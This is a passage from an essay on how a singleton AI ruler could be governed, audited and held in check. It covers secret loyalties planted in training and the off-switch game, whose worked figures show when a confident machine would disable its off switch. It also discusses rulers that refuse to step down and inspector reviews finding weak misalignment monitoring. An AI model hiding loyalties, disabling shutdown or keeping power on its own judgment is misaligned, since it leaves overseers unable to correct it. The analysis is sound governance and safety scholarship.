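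Dishonesty makes this worse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. One of its main concerns is secret loyalty, in which someone who helps to build a system trains it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Such a system could pass its loyalty on to later systems it helped to build. Even if a council voted in public that the AI must be loyal to no one, a saboteur on the training team could still give it a secret loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends that developers publish the rules their systems are supposed to follow and that experts audit the systems for hidden loyalties.

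On this view, a claim about governance is worth little unless someone can compare it with the machine. A published design is also worth little without information about its governance, because people can't tell from today's weights who can replace them tomorrow, just as they couldn't tell from the NSA's published seeds how the agency had picked them.

Having both open governance and an open design would be worth more than the sum of the two, because each makes the other easier to use. Sheshadri and colleagues noted that the harder part of an audit is working out what to suspect, and a good governance record can help with that. It might show that one contractor handled the last stage of training alone, or that the council narrowly rejected a rule that somebody badly wanted. Auditors could then check the design for that contractor's influence or for the rejected rule. If they searched competently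 and found nothing, people would have some reason to believe the council's minutes.

### A laboratory that has to close

An example shows how much each kind of openness helps someone who lives under the system. Suppose a singleton closes any laboratory whose chance of starting a pandemic exceeds one in 10,000 a year, a limit set by its governing council. The singleton estimates an influenza laboratory's risk at one in 4,000 and orders the laboratory to stop work without giving reasons.

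Two things have gone wrong. The estimate relies on an old record. The laboratory has since installed new filters that cut its risk to a quarter of the estimate, or one in 16,000, which is within the limit. The council had also planned a limit of one in 1,000, which the laboratory would have met even with its old filters, but set a stricter one after a rival institute lobbied for it.

| | What the laboratory can learn | What it can contest | What it can change |
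|---|---|---|---|
| Closed design, closed governance | Only that it must close | Nothing in particular, because it doesn't know which facts mattered | Nothing |
| Open design, closed governance | By running the system on its own data, that the old filters lead to closure and the new ones don't, and that the limit is one in 10,000 | The outdated record | Nothing |
| Closed design, open governance | The limit, who voted for it, and the rival's lobbying | The limit and the way the council chose it | Nothing |
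| Open design, open governance | All of the above | The outdated record and the limit | Nothing |

The second row is based on the generous assumptions that the laboratory has enough computing power to run the system and that the published version is the one that made the decision. If both are true, the laboratory can find the factual mistake by changing one input and seeing whether the answer changes, without understanding any of the weights. But it doesn't know who set the limit or why, so it has nobody to approach about it.

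In the third row, the laboratory can embarrass the council but can't explain why it was closed. It calculates that it is well within the published limit. The order could be the result of an outdated record, a different theory of how viruses spread, or a secret instruction to protect the rival. The laboratory can't tell which, and neither can a journalist who has read every page of the minutes.

The last column is the same throughout because nobody in the example has to listen. To change anything, the laboratory needs shared control, such as a court that can reverse the order or an election that can replace the council. Whether people could accept a fully open ruler that never had to listen is a separate question. If there were a court, much would depend on what its judges could see. Judges with confidential access to the system could try the new filters themselves and reopen the laboratory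 within a day, without anyone having to publish the design. With open governance and such a court, the laboratory would lose very little if the code stayed closed.

An even easier remedy would be for the system to state its reasons. If it had said "Your filters are inadequate," the laboratory could have corrected the record, provided that this was the real reason.

### Whether a benevolent ruler may hide its reasons

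Immanuel Kant proposed a test for cases like this in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). By this test, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it, which Kant calls its maxim, to everyone would defeat the plan by leading people to resist it. For example, a government that signs treaties but means to break them whenever it likes fails the test, since no one would sign a treaty with a government that admitted this.

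The test allows many secrets. Police can announce that they search suspected bomb factories without warning, and the searches still work. Similarly, a singleton could announce that it withholds any calculation that would teach people to make a dangerous virus. But it could not announce that it closes laboratories whose discoveries might weaken its hold on power, on the pretext that they are unsafe. CEV would pass in this respect, since Yudkowsky said in advance that it might not disclose its reasoning.

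Kant also saw that an unjust plan can succeed even when it is made public, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide it. A singleton would have that power, so it could announce a cruel policy and still carry it out. Kant's test is therefore most useful before launch, while the project still needs other people's cooperation or ignorance. After launch, the test would be useful only if one imagined announcing the policy to people who could still refuse.

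Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, reached a very different conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics*. Suppose a tax official quietly cancels the debt of a family that can't pay. The family gains a great deal and the treasury loses almost nothing. If word got out, thousands might stop paying. Someone who judges actions only by their results should say that the official acts rightly as long as nobody hears about it. Sidgwick accepted that secrecy can make an action right. He also saw that most people would misapply the principle, so he added that those who accept it should keep the principle itself fairly secret.

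The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned this as "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. The phrase suggests an elite that knows the true morality and acts on it, but finds it useful for everyone else to believe in and live by simpler rules.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick by arguing that if results determine what is right, it will sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to recommend in public. They think accepting this helps explain why people should be consequentialists even if they disapprove of some of the theory's implications. Brad Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, replies to their attack on his theory, which requires moral rules to be suitable for public acknowledgement. People must be able to know the rules, teach them to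 children and use them to justify their behaviour to one another, which they can't do with a rule that works only while most people are unaware of it.

Both sides write about morality in general, but a ruler's secrecy differs from the tax official's. The official makes one small exception, and a mistake would do little harm. A ruler that hides its reasons as a matter of policy also hides its mistakes, and even someone who cares only about results should count that as a drawback.

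Suppose the system closes 1,000 laboratories, 20 of them by mistake, and each mistake does 10 units of harm. If the system published its reasons, the laboratories could get 15 of the mistakes reversed, which would save 150 units. Publishing all 1,000 explanations would then be worthwhile if they did less than 0.15 units of harm each on average. Now suppose that one of them contains instructions for making a virus, and that releasing it would do 10,000 units of harm. Publishing everything would do far more harm than good, but hiding the other 999 would gain nothing, so the best policy is to withhold only the dangerous one. Judged by results, a fallible ruler may therefore keep particular secrets but has a poor case for general secrecy.

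If the ruler never made mistakes, there would be nothing to reverse, and this argument for publication would largely disappear. Hooker's argument would remain, because people could still want a justification for what the ruler did to them. The disagreement therefore matters most when the ruler is known to be benevolent and almost infallible, though its subjects would have trouble knowing this if it didn't explain itself.

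Sidgwick's view creates another difficulty for relying on open governance. A ruler who believed in secret morality would also believe in keeping that belief secret. It would publish attractive goals and reasons whether or not they were the real ones. If honest and dishonest rulers would both publish the same document, the document is no evidence of which kind of ruler wrote it. People would need to check the document against what the system was really doing, so someone would still need to examine the design.

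### Who would see what under two proposed projects

In practice, proposals to govern advanced AI provide for disclosing much less than a full record of who chose its goals and why. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) uses "open" in another sense, to mean that investors all over the world could buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI. Bostrom intends this model for the period before full superintelligence, not as a permanent world order. In one version, however, the host government helps a single company get far ahead and suppresses its competitors, which could make that company nearly a singleton.

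The company's ownership would be open. Bostrom hopes that foreign governments and wealthy individuals with a stake in the company would have less reason to race against or sabotage it, and that long-established property law would hold up better than an institution invented for the purpose. He is less keen on disclosure. He counts a listed company's reporting duties among the drawbacks of listing, because they might reveal sensitive information to competitors, and he mentions the stock exchanges of Bermuda and the Cayman Islands as a way to minimize those duties.

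He argues that this would still be more representative than a national project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of humanity, shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92.

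That is a small advantage, and for influence it holds only if every share carries the same number of votes. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and he suggests that founders and other key parties might get the most powerful class. If 1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes.

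Bostrom proposes giving other countries shared control that doesn't depend on seeing anything. Each participating country could hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the company's data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries, but no fewer, could shut down the data centres by withholding their messages. He proposes this mainly as a defence against the host government seizing the company, but the countries could also use it to stop a system whose goals they had come to distrust.

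The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a joint project of governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project's structure on Intelsat, the international consortium that built a satellite network. MacAskill describes the plan as work in progress and probably wrong in its details. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would give it a monopoly, at least for a time.

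The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that refrained from building rival systems 10 per cent. Other members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including constraints on the AI's goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

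The published rules have a loophole. Companies may buy some of the 23 per cent but don't get to vote. If companies bought all of it and only countries' votes counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is a two-thirds majority on its own. The founders' separate agreement would then be the only remaining check, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal doesn't require it. Because the rules are public, anyone can find this problem and ask for a correction before anything is built, which is a small example of what open governance can do.

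Under Forethought's plan, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. The leaders of all the founding countries could also switch off the data centres. The draft treaty says that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. But the plan doesn't require anyone to publish the goals the members finally adopt, how they voted or why, or provide for auditors to check the system for secret loyalties. Citizens of the founding countries would have to rely on their governments to ask about these things.

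*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes fewer new mechanisms than these plans do, and more disclosure. It recommends that companies and governments reveal what their systems can do and what rules those systems follow, so that several independent groups could notice an attempt to seize power. It focuses on preventing a small group from taking control and doesn't propose who should set the goals of a system that governs everyone.

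### Inspectors who see what the public can't

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has begun to show a few outsiders material that it won't publish. One is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind Anthropic's safety decisions could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

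The terms are in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

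A review from October 2026 shows what withheld evidence can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They worked under older terms, so they read the company's internal version of the report but did not have the deeper access that Anthropic has since granted. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing.

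Their best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewers with access to non-public material had also found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

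The next review showed the limits of this arrangement. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic made redactions, which METR had the right to disclose, along with whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. He adds that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research.

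Readers of such a review at least know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. They can discount the conclusion or press the company to release more. But they have to trust METR most on the points where its evidence was most important.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before the new terms, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't do the job at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which is worth a good deal of money.

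The October terms address part of this criticism by letting METR publish its conclusions without permission, but they don't change who chooses the evaluator or who can end the arrangement. METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic in print, which is good evidence that it isn't simply doing the company a favour, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened the company's survival.

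Inspectors of a singleton would need a position that neither the system nor its makers could take away. Several rival countries might appoint them, and the system might need their regular consent to keep running. Bostrom's signed messages could enforce that requirement if the inspectors held some of the keys. Expelling the inspectors would then stop the data centres, not just cause a scandal, as long as nobody had tampered with the hardware. They could also hear the influenza laboratory's appeal, since they could run the system with the new filters and publish the result but not the system itself.

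Inspection can't fully replace open governance. METR can judge whether a company's account of its risks is sound, but it has no special standing to decide what a ruler should aim at. The public can't dispute the choice of aims unless it knows which goals the ruler's makers chose and which they rejected.

### A structure that everyone can read

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, released on 26 October 2026, shows that a company can disclose its governance in detail without giving public shareholders control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares, of which the public can buy only Class A. These shares carry one vote each, but together they can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the vote.

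A single Class F share carries the other 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders combined. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Based on the filing's figures, the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would not affect their control.

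The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets its trustees choose a majority of the board. The trustees' names are public and include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the trust's power also exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's requirement for an independent nominating committee. The company also disclosed that it is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

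According to the filing, Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that it protects the company's stated mission from investors who might care only about profit. Those investors don't represent humanity either, and giving them control would not have given a say to the many people who are affected by the technology but own no shares.

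According to the filing, the Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. Shareholders will then vote on about a third of the board at a time, while the trust keeps its power to choose the majority of directors indefinitely. The public can read these arrangements years in advance but has no vote to change them.

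## The objection that no amount of openness is enough

People can know all about a power and still have no way to resist it. In the most open version of the influenza laboratory example, the laboratory learned of both the outdated record and the rival's lobbying, and it still had to close. Some critics think this powerlessness is what is wrong with a singleton, and that publishing everything wouldn't fix it. Alex Komoroske, a software entrepreneur, argues in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* that there is no such thing as a good dictator, because whatever the dictator intends, the structure leaves no room for error, no means of changing course and no escape.

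Komoroske worries about AI companies that know too much about their users, and he accepts that a few providers may have to run the largest models. His argument also applies to a singleton. It combines a complaint about results, that mistakes go uncorrected, with a complaint about status, that nobody should have to live at another's mercy. A ruler that made no mistakes would escape the first complaint but not the second.

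### The kindly master

Philip Pettit gives the fullest account of the complaint about status. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him live much as he likes. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree even though nobody interferes with him, because the master could interfere tomorrow, and the slave has every reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

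Interference doesn't always involve domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the owner wants it back the same night and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on terms the owner set and can end. A singleton might restrain people in the same way if they could amend or stop it. If they couldn't, they would be in the slave's position, however well it treated them.

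A master could let a slave read his diary and explain every decision in advance. The slave would be better at predicting the master but no freer. On this view, openness is valuable when it helps people use a power they already have, but it doesn't by itself give them one. Kant made a similar complaint in a 1793 essay on theory and practice. He said the greatest despotism imaginable was a government that cares for its subjects as a father cares for young children, because they must rely on the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy and on his kindness to make them so.

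Defenders of a singleton can reply that people already live at one another's mercy. Someone living within range of nuclear missiles depends on the restraint of foreign governments they had no part in choosing. Pettit himself worries about domination by private parties as well as by the state. A singleton might end much of the domination that now exists among people and states, but it would subject everyone to one power that nobody could contest. Anyone who treats domination as one evil among several could accept that trade. The objection therefore shows that people would lose something important even under a perfect singleton, but not that every alternative is better.

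### Mistakes that nobody outside can correct

Kant also warned against world rule directly. In *Perpetual Peace*, he preferred separate states, despite the danger of war, to a universal monarchy in which one power had absorbed the others. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so that a soulless despotism would destroy the seeds of good before collapsing into anarchy. He wanted peace to come from a balance among vigorous rivals, and he proposed a federation of free states.

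Part of this argument depends on orders taking weeks to reach a distant province, as they did in the eighteenth century. An AI could enforce the same law everywhere at once. Kant's reason for expecting the despotism to collapse would then no longer hold, and people would lose the escape that a collapse would have given them.

Bostrom gives a similar warning in the paper that introduced the singleton. States can turn bad too, but if a singleton does, a whole civilization goes bad with it. He lists several things that limit the damage in a world of many states, none of which would help the subjects of a bad singleton. Competitors may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and inventions made elsewhere may eventually reach it. Better-run societies may also inspire reform or revolution.

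Over a long enough period, the ability to recover can matter more than a low chance of turning bad. Suppose that a good government has a 10 per cent chance of turning bad in any century, and that a bad one, under pressure from its neighbours, has a 50 per cent chance of recovering. In the long run, about one government in six will be bad at any time. Now suppose that a singleton has only a 1 per cent chance of turning bad in any century but can never recover. For about 1,800 years, it is less likely to be bad than one of those governments. After about 6,900 years, it is as likely to be bad as good, and the chance that it is bad keeps rising. The result would be different if the singleton's chance of turning bad fell towards zero, as it might for a machine that reliably kept its goals, or if separate states would destroy one another first, as the coordination argument suggests.

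Bostrom adds that some singletons would waste resources on extra layers of bureaucracy. He also says that trying to create one by force could be dangerous while other powers were still strong, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too.

### Totalitarianism and lock-in

In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan explains why a tyranny's survival may depend on having no outsiders. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader stays committed to it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to either expose its future leaders to demoralizing influences from abroad or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its heirs ignorant. Caplan therefore sees great danger in both technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and political movement towards world government. An AI ruler would combine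 the two, since it wouldn't need an heir.

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He offers these figures as guesses that make disagreement clearer.

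The 0.1 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because a world government can hardly exist alongside as many countries as there are now. The 25 per cent figure is more useful, since it means that Caplan puts the odds at three to one against this kind of tyranny even if the world united. Taken at face value, his figures imply that uniting the world would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of something equally bad by about 25 percentage points. If the alternative is extinction, the cut may have to be larger still, since he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. In a later Econlib post (2008), he warns that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for this greater one.

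Caplan also names two benefits of competition between governments that have nothing to do with tyranny. Governments that might lose people and capital have a reason to treat both well, and people can compare policies when countries try different ones. A well-meaning world government would lose these benefits too.

Lock-in, a state of affairs that people can't change or can change only with great difficulty, can happen without a tyrant. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord distinguishes permanent dystopias that a small group forces on everyone else, those that nobody wants but nobody can coordinate to escape, and those that most people want because they don't realize how much better the world could have been. An open and popular singleton could produce the third kind, since everyone might read its goals and mistakenly approve of them. Suppose it served only human welfare, and people concluded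 three centuries later that animal suffering matters just as much. If they couldn't change its goals, it would keep enforcing a view they had abandoned.

CEV is meant to avoid this, though the system itself would judge which changes of mind count as learning and which as mistakes. Goertzel considered a different answer some years before he proposed the AI Nanny. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) describes an "AI Big Brother", a dictator that has stability as a main goal, keeps the peace and stops people from developing dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred an AI that would keep improving itself while it tried to maximize happiness, growth and choice. Such an AI wouldn't freeze the world in place, but if two beings wanted incompatible things, it would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth in the universe. It would give people's choices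 a lot of weight, but it would judge them by a standard that people hadn't set, and on Pettit's view it would still dominate them.

### The Extropians' argument of August 2001

Members of the Extropians list were arguing about these problems before most of this work appeared. On 3 August 2001, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute defended the Sysop against a poster who used the name Reason. Atkins wrote that a single disaster with nanotechnology or AI could wipe everyone out, and asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?" (Atkins 2001, *Stem Cell Debate*). Anders Sandberg replied that morning under a new subject line. His message quotes Atkins, who was quoting Reason, so a reader could easily credit Atkins's question to Reason.

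Sandberg (2001) argues in *Sysops and enlightened despots* that an enlightened despot can't exist, because such a ruler would need accurate information about everybody's preferences. No human could have that information, and an AI could have it only by handling about as much information as the whole society does. Whenever anything in the society became more complex, the AI would have to grow too. Either the AI would have to limit growth, or people would live in a system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

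Atkins (2001), in *Sysops and enlightened despots*, replied the same day that the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most complex being it watched. Once it had evaluated something new, it could store the result and send copies of itself wherever they were needed. He expected the overhead to be fairly steady, like that of electricity or government. This is a good answer if threats come one at a time, but it is weaker if they come from combinations, because a million people form about 500 billion pairs, and two acts that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Atkins also addressed intelligence rather than capacity, so he largely did not answer Sandberg's point about the amount of watching required.

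Sandberg also suspected that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. A Sysop would have to confine people to the small range of technologies it could check, or accept some risk. Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself. But a simulation shows only what something does during the simulated time, so it can't establish that the thing will never do harm. The Sysop could instead keep watching and step in when trouble began, provided it began slowly enough.

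A Sysop might even cause a disaster by coming across a threat while searching for threats. Sandberg thought that people might then die because it had denied them the dispersal and freedom that could have saved some of them. Atkins replied that it would warn everyone it could, and that it could change its mind if the arrangement failed. This reply makes it harder to defend Yudkowsky's claim that such a mind could protect people as solidly as a law of physics does. On Pettit's account only agents can dominate, so a mountain range that blocks someone's way does not dominate them, but a Sysop that can change its mind could.

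Sandberg objected most strongly to the choice Atkins had offered. He said it rested on two debatable assumptions, that some technologies are instantly and totally devastating and that the only remedy is to keep them in as few hands as possible. His alternative was a world that never settles down, in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse, and thought that simple answers such as the Sysop attract people partly because they are easy to state. Atkins said he was eager to hear of something better, but that gambling wasn't better. He argued that humanity's surviving the threat of nuclear war so far didn't guarantee that it would survive once six billion individuals had far greater powers.

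Neither man estimated how likely a disaster was to leave nobody to develop the countermeasures. Sandberg's world won't last if that is likely, but if it is very unlikely, Atkins was asking people to accept a permanent ruler for too little in return.

Reason asked how the Sysop would stop people from using their freedom to dismantle it and set up something worse. Atkins answered in his second message in *Stem Cell Debate* that the Sysop would prevent them. Everyone would be completely free, except to interfere with people who didn't want it. They could even get rid of the Sysop, if they could convince it that this was "the most Friendly action". Atkins took freedom to be the absence of interference, but for Pettit, a slave who can leave only by persuading his master to agree is still a slave.

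### Whether anyone can bind a singleton

A singleton can by definition defeat any challenger, so whether a limit on it can hold depends on who belongs to it. In a democratic world republic, voters can dismiss every official without threatening the republic, because the voters are part of the agency that rules. If the singleton is a machine and people are only its subjects, a vote to shut it down is a threat that the machine can defeat. Any limit would then last only as long as the machine chose to respect it. Thomas Hobbes made the same point about human sovereigns when he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound."

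Constitutions have restrained human rulers partly because rulers need help. Dean Ball (2026) explains in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies can adapt to AI, warns that machines could soon do the fighting and the administration, and that states could live on the output of data centres. Such a government would have much less reason to bargain with its people. A machine that ruled the world would have even less reason to do so, and each of the usual proposals for limiting it faces this problem.

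Bostrom's answer to the loss of outside correction is that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it. People could then compare ways of life, copy what worked and move between societies. This would restore both of Caplan's benefits for the local governments, but not for the singleton, which would have no competitor to copy or to lose people to. A mistake in one of its universal rules would affect every society, and the singleton could end the variety whenever it liked.

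Atkins compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which rules certain things out without limiting what people build on it. A remit this small would leave most of life alone, but the singleton's powers would have to be far broader than its remit. To stop every dangerous experiment, it would need to be able to inspect every laboratory and overpower anyone who resisted. Someone would also have to interpret the remit, and a machine charged only with preventing catastrophe might reasonably count a movement to abolish it as a step towards catastrophe. Pettit's test concerns what a ruler could do, so on his view a narrow remit helps only if somebody else can enforce it.

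A fixed end date has the same weakness. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, but in 44 BC, when no rival army could stop him, Julius Caesar took the office for life. A machine wouldn't need Caesar's ambition to do the same. If the danger that justified its rule still existed on the last day, its concern for people would be a reason to stay in power. Goertzel's AI Nanny is supposed to have strong inhibitions that prevent this, but it would hand power to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people.

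An off switch seems stronger because it doesn't depend on a date. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study when a machine whose goal is to do what people value would not disable its off switch. Suppose a plan is worth either 10 or −10 to people, and the machine puts the chance that it is good at 60 per cent. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first lets a person who knows whether the plan is good stop a bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it does better by leaving the person in control of the switch.

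Now suppose that the machine is 99 per cent sure the plan is good, and that the person judges correctly only 90 per cent of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.8. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 10, or 8.9, because the person will sometimes stop a good plan. The machine does better by disabling the switch. A ruler's concern for its subjects gives it less reason to let them stop it as its knowledge grows and as they make more mistakes. Designers could make obeying the switch a goal in itself, but people would then depend on the machine having and keeping that goal, which outsiders would find hard to check.

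People might also be afraid to use the switch. If the machine ran the food supply and guarded against engineered diseases, switching it off could kill millions. A switch is more credible if people can take back one function at a time and practise doing without the machine.

The last safeguard is a right to leave. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2017) supports globalization but opposes a global government. In the Cato Institute's version, his main reason is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". He adds that world government would worsen the problem of ill-informed voters and might become totalitarian. A singleton could let people settle elsewhere as long as they never became strong enough to challenge it. If they grew powerful beyond its control, it might soon stop being a singleton.

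Leaving also protects the people who stay, but only if the ruler loses something when others go. A king loses taxes and soldiers, but a machine that needs neither could let half the population leave and treat the rest no better.

These limits work best when people outside the machine can enforce them, but the machine is then a powerful tool of a larger order that includes those people, not the singleton itself. Under Bostrom's proposal for signed messages, any six of nine countries could shut down the data centres. This would create such an order for as long as the machine couldn't get around the keys. It would come closer to satisfying Pettit, at least for people who control their own governments. But it would also bring back some of the problem a singleton is meant to solve, because six governments that wanted to build a forbidden weapon could switch off the system that was there to stop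 them. Requiring eight countries would make that harder, but it would also make it harder for the victims of a bad decision to get relief.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 some of the people building advanced AI were arguing in public about whether humanity should ever give a machine such power. On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic who said some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Mills also reported that a product vision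 slide, several years old and revealed in litigation, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

The article connected this view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei had told The New York Times that people would want to hand AI the decisions that lives and safety depend on. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

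Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that this argument applies word for word to government by AI. His argument is close to Pettit's objection because it doesn't depend on the ruler making mistakes.

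He distinguished government from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He had mixed views on automating those tasks, and he thought companies, governments and individuals would each decide some of the hard cases. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He also defended his earlier remark that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to protect democracy, pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used in such weapons. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its story.

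The rivals had made their statements without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) reports his argument that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and safety as the only question, overlook other choices about the future. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that he called curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch". Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors", though he also backs technology meant to help them keep up. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity,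 not robots.

None of the executives defended a handover of government on the record, so the dispute was largely about who held the view. Ball told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, and that some people there think a handover would be good while others only expect one. Nobody Mills or Castro quotes suggests that making the system's design public would make a handover acceptable.

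Amodei's distinction is easiest to apply when people can take a task back. The owner of a self-driving car can sell it, so letting it drive isn't submission. But many small delegations could add up to a large one. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that gives only his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened throughout the economy, people could lose control of it without anyone deciding to hand it over. Amodei accepts a version of this worry for AI research. He thinks it would be unsafe to let Claude build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision.

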